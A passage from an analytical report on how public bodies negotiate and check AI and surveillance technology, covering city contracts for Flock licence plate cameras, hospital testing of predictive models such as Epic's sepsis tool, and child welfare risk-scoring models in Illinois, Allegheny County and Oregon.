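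Police purchases can also bypass a city's review. San Diego's police department signed a contract for Flock Nova, a surveillance-related platform, in December 2025 without the city's public oversight process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that police say the platform was exempt. Either way, the review could not influence the terms.

### Contract disputes over licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, the US company that makes Nova, is best known for cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. Police use them to find stolen vehicles and missing people. Departments can also search each other's cameras, so most disputes are about data terms, especially whether immigration authorities can access the data. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cites a count by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of more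 than 55 localities that ended contracts with the company in the year to July 2026.

Many cities have bargained with one vendor over similar terms, so we can compare them more easily than buyers of different products. But news reports cover mayors and protests more than the negotiators' technical skills.

#### A ban on AI training

Idaho Falls, a city of fewer than 100,000 people, won one of the clearest concessions. After residents objected to its 2025 agreement with Flock, the city's legal department negotiated an amendment that bars the company from training AI on local camera data. The council approved it unanimously in July 2026 (Carder, *Idaho Falls City Council amends Flock Safety contract following privacy concerns*, 2026).

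The Los Angeles Police Department wanted the same ban and more. The department, which is the third-largest in the US and has 138 Flock cameras, let its agreement expire in June 2026. Its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said it would not use Flock again until a contract settled its concerns about privacy, security and data sharing. According to Rogelberg's *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (2026), the new contract would give the department ownership of all data and metadata and stop Flock from passing any of it on. The department could wait because it also had plate data from two other vendors, Axon and Motorola. It was still negotiating on 23 July (Barajas, *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?*, 2026).

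So lawyers in a small city obtained a term that a huge department with a technology chief was still seeking. Los Angeles was asking for much more, which may explain the delay. Still, the Idaho Falls amendment suggests that a buyer can get a training ban through contracting capacity and public pressure, without engineers. But a lawyer alone probably can't find out whether Flock obeys the ban.

#### Denver's $100,000 fine

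Denver's cameras had been open to more than 80 law enforcement agencies and to four FBI agents in Colorado. In 2025 the city council rejected a two-year extension of the Flock contract. Shortly before the vote, and without a new contract clause, the police switched off the feature that let departments across the country search Denver's cameras, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025).

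That October, Mayor Mike Johnston extended the contract for five months at no cost. CBS News reports that Flock would owe $100,000, and might lose the contract, if it shared data with the federal government. Other police forces had to sign an agreement not to pass the data to federal authorities. The city also banned searches related to immigration or reproductive health care (Axios, *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal*, 2025).

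The vendor offered five free months and accepted such a fine, so it clearly didn't want to lose the customer. The council's vote and the protests therefore probably gave the mayor leverage. It is unclear what part technical staff played. The extension was worth less than $500,000, so it did not need the council's approval. Council member Flor Alvidrez complained to Denver7, a local television station, that no members of the city's task force had taken part in the talks.

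The fine deters Flock only if the city is likely to discover a breach. The ACLU of Colorado argued that federal agencies still had other ways to get the data.

In February 2026 Johnston dropped Flock for Axon, which already supplied the police with body cameras. Colorado Politics (2026) put the new contract at $150,000 for one year. Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reported that it would bar sharing data with federal authorities and limit how long the data is stored. Denver could turn to a rival vendor regardless of what its staff knew about the technology.

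#### Terms for leaving

A city has little leverage during a contract that is expensive to leave. In December 2025, three members of the East Palo Alto council in California voted for a three-year renewal with Flock and assured residents that the city could cancel if anyone misused the cameras. But the Mountain View Voice reports that the city could not get a refund if it left, and that the council later kept the contract against its staff's recommendation. The staff could only advise, like many of the reviewers Johnson and colleagues interviewed.

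The city of Everett, in Washington state, has a contract for a radar system that works with Flock's police drones. It can withdraw without penalty for 365 days. After that it generally can't, and it owes $450,000 a year. Flock also owns the aggregated and anonymised data it derives from the service, so a clause giving the city its own data would not cover everything Flock learns from the service.

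In March 2026 Berkeley city staff proposed renewing the contract for the city's Flock cameras and buying other police technology through Omnia, a purchasing cooperative. Buying this way met the city's competition rules, according to a City of Berkeley (2026) staff report. The police oversight board and residents, who were outside the purchasing process, objected to the data-sharing practices, Flock's licence to use city data and the difficulty of leaving the contract. A further City of Berkeley (2026) document proposed a right to end the contract for any reason, with no further payments, at the same price. A city can evidently ask for its own terms even when it buys through a cooperative. A Citizen Portal summary of the meeting indicates that the council decided to hold an open competition for the wider purchase instead, and extended the existing camera contract by up to 12 months in the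 meantime.

Boulder, Colorado, has also opened a competition in which the city will consider only bidders that show they follow its data-sharing principles. This uses the city's leverage when it is greatest, before it has chosen a vendor.

Some elected bodies have taken more control of these contracts without hiring any experts. In August 2026 the city commission in Kalamazoo, Michigan, voted unanimously to require its own approval for Flock contracts (Russell, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission approval will now be required for Flock contracts*). Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock contract that month but imposed new oversight on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*).

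Fresno, California, left Flock in November. Morano (2026), in *Fresno drops Flock. Who will they work with instead?*, described the company as having cornered the market. That dominance protected Flock less than one might expect, perhaps because a city can manage without licence plate cameras. Office software is essential to a city, which may be why the employees in the seven-city study found its AI features so hard to refuse.

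#### Limits that the software did not enforce

San José, where the GovAI Coalition began, kept its Flock cameras. In March 2026 its council tightened the city's own rules for the system, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026), and it planned to limit data storage to 30 days. A city can make such changes without persuading its vendor to accept new terms, as long as the software does what the rules require.

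Mountain View's police chief, Michael Canfield, designed the city's camera programme to prohibit searches from outside the state and access for immigration enforcement, according to the Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). But an audit by his department found that federal agencies had been able to search the data. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reported that a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of the 30 cameras since their installation, and that more than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The board said that Flock had enabled both federal and statewide access without telling the city.

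Canfield told the council, "We did not know this was going on" (San José Spotlight, 2026). He shut down the cameras on 2 February, and the council ended the contract three weeks later. Rogelberg reports a similar problem in Oxnard, another California city, where an audit found that Flock had enabled a nationwide search despite the police department's settings. Flock says that customers can give certain agencies access, depending on local and state law.

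Mountain View's police knew which searches to forbid, so better advice on what to ask for would not have prevented the problem. They needed someone to compare the rules with the system's settings and searches. The department eventually did this itself, and could presumably have done it a year earlier.

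## Do hospitals that build their own models check the ones they buy?

Mountain View's police could have found the unauthorised searches earlier by comparing their rules with what the system was doing. Hospitals can run a similar check on a predictive model, such as one that estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate or miss an appointment. They hold the patients' records, so they don't need to ask the vendor how often the predictions came true. Researchers have asked thousands of US hospitals whether they run such checks.

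### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends an IT survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 responses in *Health Affairs*. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of these users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

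According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had developed models of their own, had high operating margins or belonged to larger health systems. Nong's team, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, thought that hospitals that built models tested more because building and testing take similar technical skills. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients also reported more testing than those that used them for billing, perhaps because hospitals thought billing tools were harmless.

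The federal health technology office, which funds the survey, published much higher rates for the same year. ASTP (2025) reported that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2023 and 73% for bias. The gap comes almost entirely from the way of counting. Hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, and the office's totals include hospitals that had evaluated only a few. Nong's figures closely match the office's figures for hospitals that had evaluated all or most:

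| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |

The stricter count is more informative because the looser one would include a hospital that tested only one model out of twenty. The stricter count also suggests that hospitals already doing tests became more thorough in 2024, while few hospitals started testing.

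*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models run outside their record software. In this larger group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 47% had also tested them for bias and monitored them after deployment. A third did none of the three consistently.

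In 2024, 15% of surveyed hospitals that used models said they didn't know whether they had tested them for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had tested them for bias. Another 82% had tested at least a few models for accuracy, so only about 3% can have answered "none". The respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, so "don't know" may mean that nobody there keeps track.

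### Which hospitals test

ASTP broke down the 2024 results by type of hospital. These are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI, and the testing columns count only those that tested all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Developed some models itself | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 46% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 53% | 74% | 61% |
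| Independent | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 55% | 76% | 62% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 56% | 80% | 64% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 38% | 52% | 45% |

Size makes a modest difference, but belonging to a health system makes a very large one. This may be partly because the survey asks about testing on data from "your hospital or health system", so a 40-bed hospital can truthfully answer yes if engineers at its parent organisation did the work. The expertise is then in-house for the system, even though the hospital itself has none.

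Customers of Epic Systems, the leading health record vendor, tested predictive models much more than other hospitals did. They may be richer or better run. But in later data, they were no more likely than similar hospitals to build predictive models, so the ability to build is unlikely to explain all of the difference in testing. Perhaps Epic's software makes testing easier.

For-profit hospitals don't fit a simple link between building models and testing them. The share that reported developing their own models fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, but the share testing for accuracy barely changed, from 85% to 83%. The drop in development probably reflects a few chains answering for many hospitals at once, and the federal office attributes some large changes to system-wide decisions. The survey therefore contains fewer independent observations than the roughly 2,000 hospitals it covers.

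### Building a model and checking a purchase

The main difficulty is that the survey's question on testing doesn't separate models that hospitals built from those they bought. Suppose a hospital uses ten models, six of which it built and tested during development. It never tested the four it bought, but it can truthfully answer that it has tested "most" of its models. A second hospital that bought all ten of its models and tested none of them has to answer "none". Hospitals that build models would then appear to test more, even if building had taught them nothing about checking a vendor's product.

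The skills presumably carry over to some extent, because the same staff can run the same calculation on a bought model. But we can't tell from the survey how often they do.

Money and shared staff may explain why some hospitals both build models and test the ones they buy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used the 2025 survey to compare hospitals, holding size, ownership, location and several other features constant. Among users of predictive AI, hospitals that belonged to a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have built a model. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margins were 15 points more likely than the rest. Large hospitals were only 2 points more likely than small ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

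"Self-developed" is also an imprecise measure of expertise. In 2025, about half of the hospitals that used AI reported self-developed tools, but Richwine and colleagues think most of these were modified commercial products, such as a bought language model with the hospital's own prompts. The label therefore covers both hospitals that only wrote prompts and hospitals that trained a model on patient records.

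Hospitals also reported on themselves, and some may have been reluctant to tell a trade association that they had never checked a tool doctors rely on. About half of the hospitals responded each year. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, but this can't correct for careful hospitals being more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't measure how good the tests were, so a weekend's work in a spreadsheet counts the same as a six-month study.

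Even if hospitals that build their own models are more likely to evaluate the ones they buy, they do so after getting the system and usually don't need the vendor's agreement. Local evaluation is therefore good evidence that a hospital is using its expertise, but not that it negotiated better terms. In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI reported that a committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, but the survey had no question about whether the committee could stop a purchase.

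### Michigan tests Epic's sepsis model

A test can still change a product if the vendor hears about it. The best-known example involves a model that Epic released in 2018 to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and each chose the score at which the software would alert staff.

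Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, compared the scores Epic's sepsis model gave during nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to the patients. They published the results in June 2021. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers found an AUC of 63%, while Epic's own information sheet gave 76–83%, as Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

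Epic's sepsis model flagged nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Epic and Michigan had measured different things. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted the illness as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in, since those came too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. To notice this difference, a buyer had to understand how the model was trained, because the 76–83% figure doesn't show it.

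Epic replied that the study had ignored the analysis and tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. It also pointed to a study in Colorado, where the model had beaten the hospital's existing warning score, and told MedCity News (*Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find*, 2021) that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. That is more than many vendors disclosed to cities. But the formula and the tuning are useful mainly to hospitals with staff who can work with them, so Epic's defence offered little protection to hospitals without such staff.

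### What Epic changed

In 2022 Epic released a new version that addressed most of these criticisms. It defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ failure, instead of by billing codes. The first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new one uses a different method that learns from each hospital's own past patients.

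Epic told Becker's that it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper may not have prompted the work. Epic may have heard complaints from customers, heard about the Michigan results early, or been due to replace an old model. Teams at several other health systems also found that the first version performed poorly, so the pressure didn't come from one customer. The published tests probably influenced what Epic built and how urgently it wanted hospitals to switch, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

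The published accounts don't describe any new clause in Michigan's contract. If Michigan influenced Epic, it did so by publishing its findings, which other customers and journalists could read. A hospital whose contract forbade it to publish test results could not have done this.

Michigan's researchers later tested the original model again, in a study of 77,000 patients, and concluded that it may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions, since it received some of its information only after staff had begun to treat for sepsis. The study also showed that such a test can take little work. The model had already scored every patient in normal use, so the researchers only had to pull the data and analyse it, as described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024).

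### Did hospitals without experts benefit?

The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. (Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 study.) They ran the old model silently in the background for comparison:

| | Old version | New version |
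|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Alerts that were right, when set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's own tests of the new version had given 83–86%, in line with these results, so its figures were a much better guide for buyers than in 2021. The alerts are still a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours.

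Epic customers can use the new version even if they don't employ a data scientist. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, and some of those hospitals had presumably never tested a model. They may have a better product because of work that expert customers did.

However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version that month, three years after Epic replaced it. Lack of expertise can't be the only reason, because a hospital can know what is wrong with a product and still find it hard to do without. Michigan's researchers had the strongest reasons to abandon the old model, yet their hospital adopted the new one only shortly before November 2024, when their data on it begin. All four health systems used the old version for live alerts until they switched. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently first, but the hospitals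 were "dependent on these models for clinical care".

Hospitals that did upgrade can't assume they got the results in the table either. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning. According to TechTarget, Epic now builds tuning into the product, which may make it manageable for a hospital with few technical staff.

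The alert setting also has to fit the hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. The model worked worst at the two large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients, and better at the systems that included community and safety-net hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study that found similar differences in the old version, using more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. Hospitals can learn from another hospital's test that a product is bad, but not that it will work for their own patients.

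### Generative tools

Generative AI has spread through hospitals faster than researchers have studied how hospitals check it. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The share using generative tools built into their record system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use, at 73% of all hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals depend more on vendors for generative AI than for predictive AI. Only 29% of those using generative AI had developed any such tool themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI.

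Hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly seem to have been slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used it in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Among these, hospitals that consistently did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than hospitals that did only one. Experts may have persuaded their hospitals to wait for better evidence, a kind of influence that wouldn't appear in any contract. But hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to have started early than those that did one, and the survey can't show why any of them waited. Customers of the record vendor Epic were also 22 percentage points more likely than customers of its rival Oracle to have adopted generative AI or to plan to within a year.

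Hospitals may have more leverage over patient chatbots than over tools that draft messages to patients. Among hospitals that use AI to draft these messages, 77% get the tool only from their record vendor, while 83% of hospitals with a patient chatbot get it only from other sources. A hospital can change its chatbot without replacing its patient record system, much as one of the cities could drop Zoom more easily than its office software. This suggests that hospitals would get better terms for chatbots, whatever their expertise.

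There is no national evidence on whether that is true. The American Hospital Association's (2026) survey form for 2026 has new detail on generative AI, including separate questions on testing it for accuracy and bias. Another question covers the share of a hospital's AI tools for which it has information on the training data, test results and intended use. But the AI section has no question about contracts, and a hospital that has this information for all its tools might have negotiated for it, or the vendor might give it to every customer. Some hospitals may also have received it without asking because federal regulators had required certified developers of health software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

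## Did child welfare agencies that owned their risk models control them better?

A hospital can test a vendor's model on its own patients, but only the vendor can rebuild it. An organisation that owns its model doesn't have to rely on a vendor to rebuild it. Three US child welfare agencies used predictive models for similar work under different arrangements. Illinois bought a vendor's tool, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania commissioned one and owned it, and Oregon adapted Allegheny's method into a tool of its own.

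Child welfare agencies run hotlines for reports of suspected abuse and neglect. Call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to "screen in" a report, which starts an investigation, or to dismiss it. A risk model scores the children in a report by comparing them with past cases. Allegheny and Oregon used scores at the screening stage, while Illinois used them to identify the most dangerous cases among children already reported.

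| | Illinois | Allegheny County | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specified the model | The vendors, Eckerd and Mindshare | The county and a university team | The state, following Allegheny's method |
| Who owned it | The vendors | The county | The state |
| What the agency could inspect | The scores, but not the formula | The variables, weights and calculations | Its own model and data |
| What the model predicted, within two years | Death or severe injury | Removal from home and, at first, a new report | Removal from home, or a new report that led to an investigation |
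| Main changes | The vendor corrected confusing wording | The county rebuilt the model and changed the rules for using it | The state added a correction for bias |
| Outcome | Dropped in 2017 | Still in use | Dropped in 2022 |

### Illinois: scores without a formula

Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit that ran child welfare services in Florida, developed Rapid Safety Feedback with a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. George Sheldon, a former Florida official, made the tool central to his plans after Illinois hired him in 2015 to run its Department of Children and Family Services, according to Sunshine State News. He awarded the contract without a competition. State inspectors later found that the department had wrongly classed the contract as a grant, according to a Chicago Tribune passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Miller's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*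 (2017).

The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 100. Miller quotes the Tribune's finding that the tool put the chance of death or severe injury at 90% or more for over 4,100 children, and at 100% for 369 of them. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers, yet some children who died had no high score. One was Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old whose family had been through at least ten abuse investigations.

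Eckerd Connects replied that the 4,100 were less than 3% of the 150,000 cases it had analysed. It said the scores showed how closely a child matched past victims, not how likely the child was to die, and that the wording on the department's portal had been confusing. It also blamed errors in the data Illinois had supplied.

Anyone in the department could have noticed the first problem without seeing the formula. If 4,100 children really had at least a 90% chance of death or severe injury, about 3,700 of them would have died or been severely injured within two years. According to official figures, 1,670 children in the entire country died from abuse and neglect in 2015. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the prediction included injuries, but the gap should have prompted someone to ask what the scores meant.

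The missed deaths were harder to explain from outside. They could have resulted from a bad model, bad data, or the difficulty of predicting something so rare. To tell these apart, the department needed to know which facts the model used and how it weighted them. Eckerd and Mindshare refused to reveal that even after the deaths, according to *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, an article by the journalist Dan Hurley reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

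The public could find out little more. Morisy (2016) filed a records request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, for the software, the contracts and any studies of the tool's accuracy. The department sent a letter and two yearly contracts.

In December 2017 Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (The Washington Times, 2017). Illinois could therefore stop using the system, but it could not repair it.

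### Allegheny: buying a model and owning it

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, built its model with outside help. It already had its own analytics staff and a data warehouse that linked records from 21 sources. In 2014 it asked for proposals, received 15, and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The total cost was $1,185,424, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Of this, $500,000 went to the university for designing the model, $280,000 to Deloitte for the technology, and $405,424, about a third, to two outside evaluations. The county also commissioned an ethics review before launch.

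The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the highest-scoring child. The first version estimated the risk that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk that someone would report the child again if it didn't.

#### What the county changed

The county could ask for changes of a kind that no customer of Rapid Safety Feedback could make. Its second version, introduced in November 2018, differed from the first in several ways:

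- It no longer predicted new reports. That score was less closely linked to serious abuse, and Black children were overrepresented in reports to begin with.
- It left out public benefits data and most mental health and addiction records, because the way agencies recorded them had changed since the model was built.
- It included the current allegation. The developers had left this out on purpose, but the screeners asked for it, and the county gave way because it made them trust the score more.
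- It used a different statistical method, called LASSO, which performed better in tests.

The county also set the rules for using the score. It now screens in the highest-scoring reports by default if any child is under 16, although a supervisor can override this. A similar rule dismisses low-scoring reports. At first it applied only if every child was at least 12, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives the current minimum age as 7, with a slightly higher maximum score. Investigators and judges never see the score.

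#### Whether it became more accurate

The first version scored 70% on the AUC measure described in the previous section, and the second scored 76%. The county had originally published a higher figure for the first version, then corrected it because of a problem with how the developers had split the data between building the model and testing it. A poor split makes a model look better than it is.

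These figures measure how well the tool predicts removals, which depend partly on the county's own decisions. The county considers removals reasonably independent because a judge orders them and the parents have a lawyer. It also checked the scores against hospital records, which child welfare staff don't control. In the first version, 0.65% of children with the highest removal score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real danger, though a child at risk of self-harm doesn't necessarily need a child abuse investigation.

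#### What the county missed

The county admits that its original quality checks were inadequate. The developers had built about 1,000 variables, many of them nearly identical, so staff who found an error had to correct each affected variable separately. When mental health agencies changed how they classified diagnoses, the model's inputs changed too, and the county had no automatic check to catch it.

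In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls into piles before running the tool. A week or two later, some families in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Frontline managers hadn't reported the change, and the county says it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It has since introduced active monitoring.

In the first year, a separate fault caused the tool to show screeners the wrong scores for some children. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose research the county summarises, found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones they were shown. The screeners knew the cases and evidently compensated for some of the tool's errors.

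The screeners still didn't understand the tool well. In a 2017 survey, 89% said they understood the data behind it, but Kawakami and colleagues later observed and interviewed screeners and found that they didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to work this out, although the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had published the weighted variables in an appendix to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Owning and publishing the model didn't give everyone in the agency a working knowledge of it.

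### Racial gaps in Allegheny

The main criticism of the Allegheny tool is that it treats Black families more harshly. The model doesn't use race as an input, but it uses records correlated with race, such as jail bookings. Through 2017, 47% of Black children had a score of 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. Erin Dalton, who led the county's data analysis, told Hurley (2018), in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?*, that all of the underlying data was biased because Black children were relatively over-surveilled.

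Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, concluded that the tool on its own would have made more racially unequal decisions than the county's workers did. Willamette Week (2022) reported that one study found the tool, given similar rates of calls, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children.

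On 27 April 2022 the county replied by sending the researchers an updated dataset and the steps it had used to prepare it. They reran every quantitative analysis and reported two days later that their main findings still held. Illinois could not have had this argument about Rapid Safety Feedback because it didn't know what was in the model.

The county's broader defence is that racial gaps narrowed after it introduced the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) compares three studies. Stanford University did one under contract to the county. Rittenhouse and colleagues did another with the county's data, and the third was a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado by Grimon and Mills. They estimated how much of the original gap between Black and white children disappeared:

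| Study | Investigations | Cases opened for services | Removals from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Allegheny | 32% (not significant) | 92% | 100% (not significant) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | 46% | 91% | 73% |
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |

The critics and the county can both be right because they are making different comparisons. In an invented example, screeners investigated 50% of Black children and 40% of white children before they had the tool, a gap of 10 points. The tool alone would have chosen 65% and 50%, a gap of 15 points, and screeners using the tool chose 47% and 41%, a gap of 6 points. The critics would compare the 6-point gap with the 15-point gap, while the county would compare it with the 10-point gap.

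If this is what happened, the benefit depends on screeners being free to disagree with the tool. Under the tool's first version, supervisors dismissed more than a third of the reports it marked "mandatory" to investigate. The county considered pushing screeners harder to follow the scores, but the critics' findings suggest that this could widen the gap. The second Stanford evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it covers October 2019 to March 2021, when the defaults for high and low scores were already in place.

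The evaluations have weaknesses too. The Stanford team compared children before and after the change, and the later period included the pandemic and other new policies. Cases opened after an investigation fell by 20%, for example, but they also fell by 18.4% for serious abuse reports, which the county must always investigate and for which it doesn't use the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by using reports the tool didn't affect as a comparison. The Colorado trial avoids it, but *Better Together?* (2025) reports wide uncertainty around its estimate that the tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points.

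Stanford's first evaluation, published in 2019, found that the tool helped the county identify more children who needed services without increasing investigations overall. It found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, though it could have detected only a very large change. There is fairly good evidence that the county's decisions became fairer by race, but much weaker evidence that owning the model was the reason, because none of these studies compared an owned model with a bought one.

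### Disabled parents

The county has less evidence on disability. Burke (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over concerns that it discriminated against families with disabilities. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, had taken their baby daughter to hospital because she refused to eat. More than a year later she was still in foster care, according to Youth Today, and her parents wondered whether the tool had singled them out. The ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that their lawyer filed a discrimination complaint and filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families, whose cases involved mental health conditions and addiction.

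The Associated Press found that some of the most influential child welfare tools specifically flag whether parents have disabilities. The developers answered that their work is transparent and their models public, Beaver County Radio reports. That is true of Allegheny's model, but a public model can still discriminate. Although the county's score affects only the decision to investigate, and a judge decides on removal, a family that the county never investigates is far less likely to face that judge.

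The county had already removed most mental health and addiction records from the second version of the tool because they had become unreliable as inputs, not to protect disabled parents. The studies it cites in its defence measured gaps by race, so they can't show whether the tool treats disabled parents fairly.

### Oregon: owning a model and giving it up

The Oregon Department of Human Services adapted its Safety at Screening tool from Allegheny's. According to the department, the tool used the current report and a year and a half of state records to estimate separately the chance that a child would be named in another report assigned for investigation within two years and the chance that the child would be removed from home. Allegheny had dropped a similar prediction of new reports, partly because it was racially skewed.

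Oregon used statistical procedures from academic research to correct its risk model for historical bias, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services report on the tool. An agency needs control of the model, and staff who understand it, to make a correction like this. But the report was meant to describe the tool's development and implementation, so it doesn't show whether the correction made screeners' decisions fairer.

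In May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool, Oregon announced that it would stop using its own. Senator Ron Wyden, who had raised concerns about racial bias, welcomed the end of what he called "untested algorithms" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2022). The department's spokesman said that officials had long been considering changes to their process and that the tool wouldn't work with the new one, according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022). Political pressure, the new process or both could explain the timing, and neither would mean that Oregon's staff had lost control of the model.

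Oregon replaced its own model with Structured Decision Making, a set of questions and rules that workers complete by hand. The nonprofit Evident Change holds the copyright in the Oregon Department of Human Services' manual, *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), so Oregon no longer owns the method it uses. However, screeners can read the rules in the manual, whereas Illinois's caseworkers could not read their formula.

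Allegheny argues that such manual tools are less accurate. It cites a California study in which 75% of the children a predictive model ranked riskiest entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen by the manual method. Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop Allegheny's tool, led that study. It measured foster care placements, which a model trained on past placements should be good at predicting.

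### Other differences between the agencies

These agencies differed in more than expertise. Allegheny's director, Marc Cherna, had been in the job since 1996, and the county had foundation money for the original procurement and a working data warehouse. Illinois had a new director, a contract awarded without competition and, according to Eckerd, faulty records. Illinois also tried to predict deaths and severe injuries, which are much rarer than foster care placements. In Allegheny, about half of the highest-scoring children whom the county investigated entered foster care within two years, which gave the developers many more cases to learn from.

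Each agency also drew attention for a different reason. Allegheny was the first to use such a tool to screen calls, and it gave researchers its data. Illinois made the news because children died, and Oregon did because it stopped using its tool. An agency that bought a vendor's model, tested it carefully and was satisfied would have attracted much less attention. Hurley's article listed Connecticut, Louisiana, Maine, Oklahoma and Tennessee as other users of Rapid Safety Feedback. Comparing those states with Illinois would isolate the effect of staff expertise much better, because they all used the same vendor and none owned the formula.

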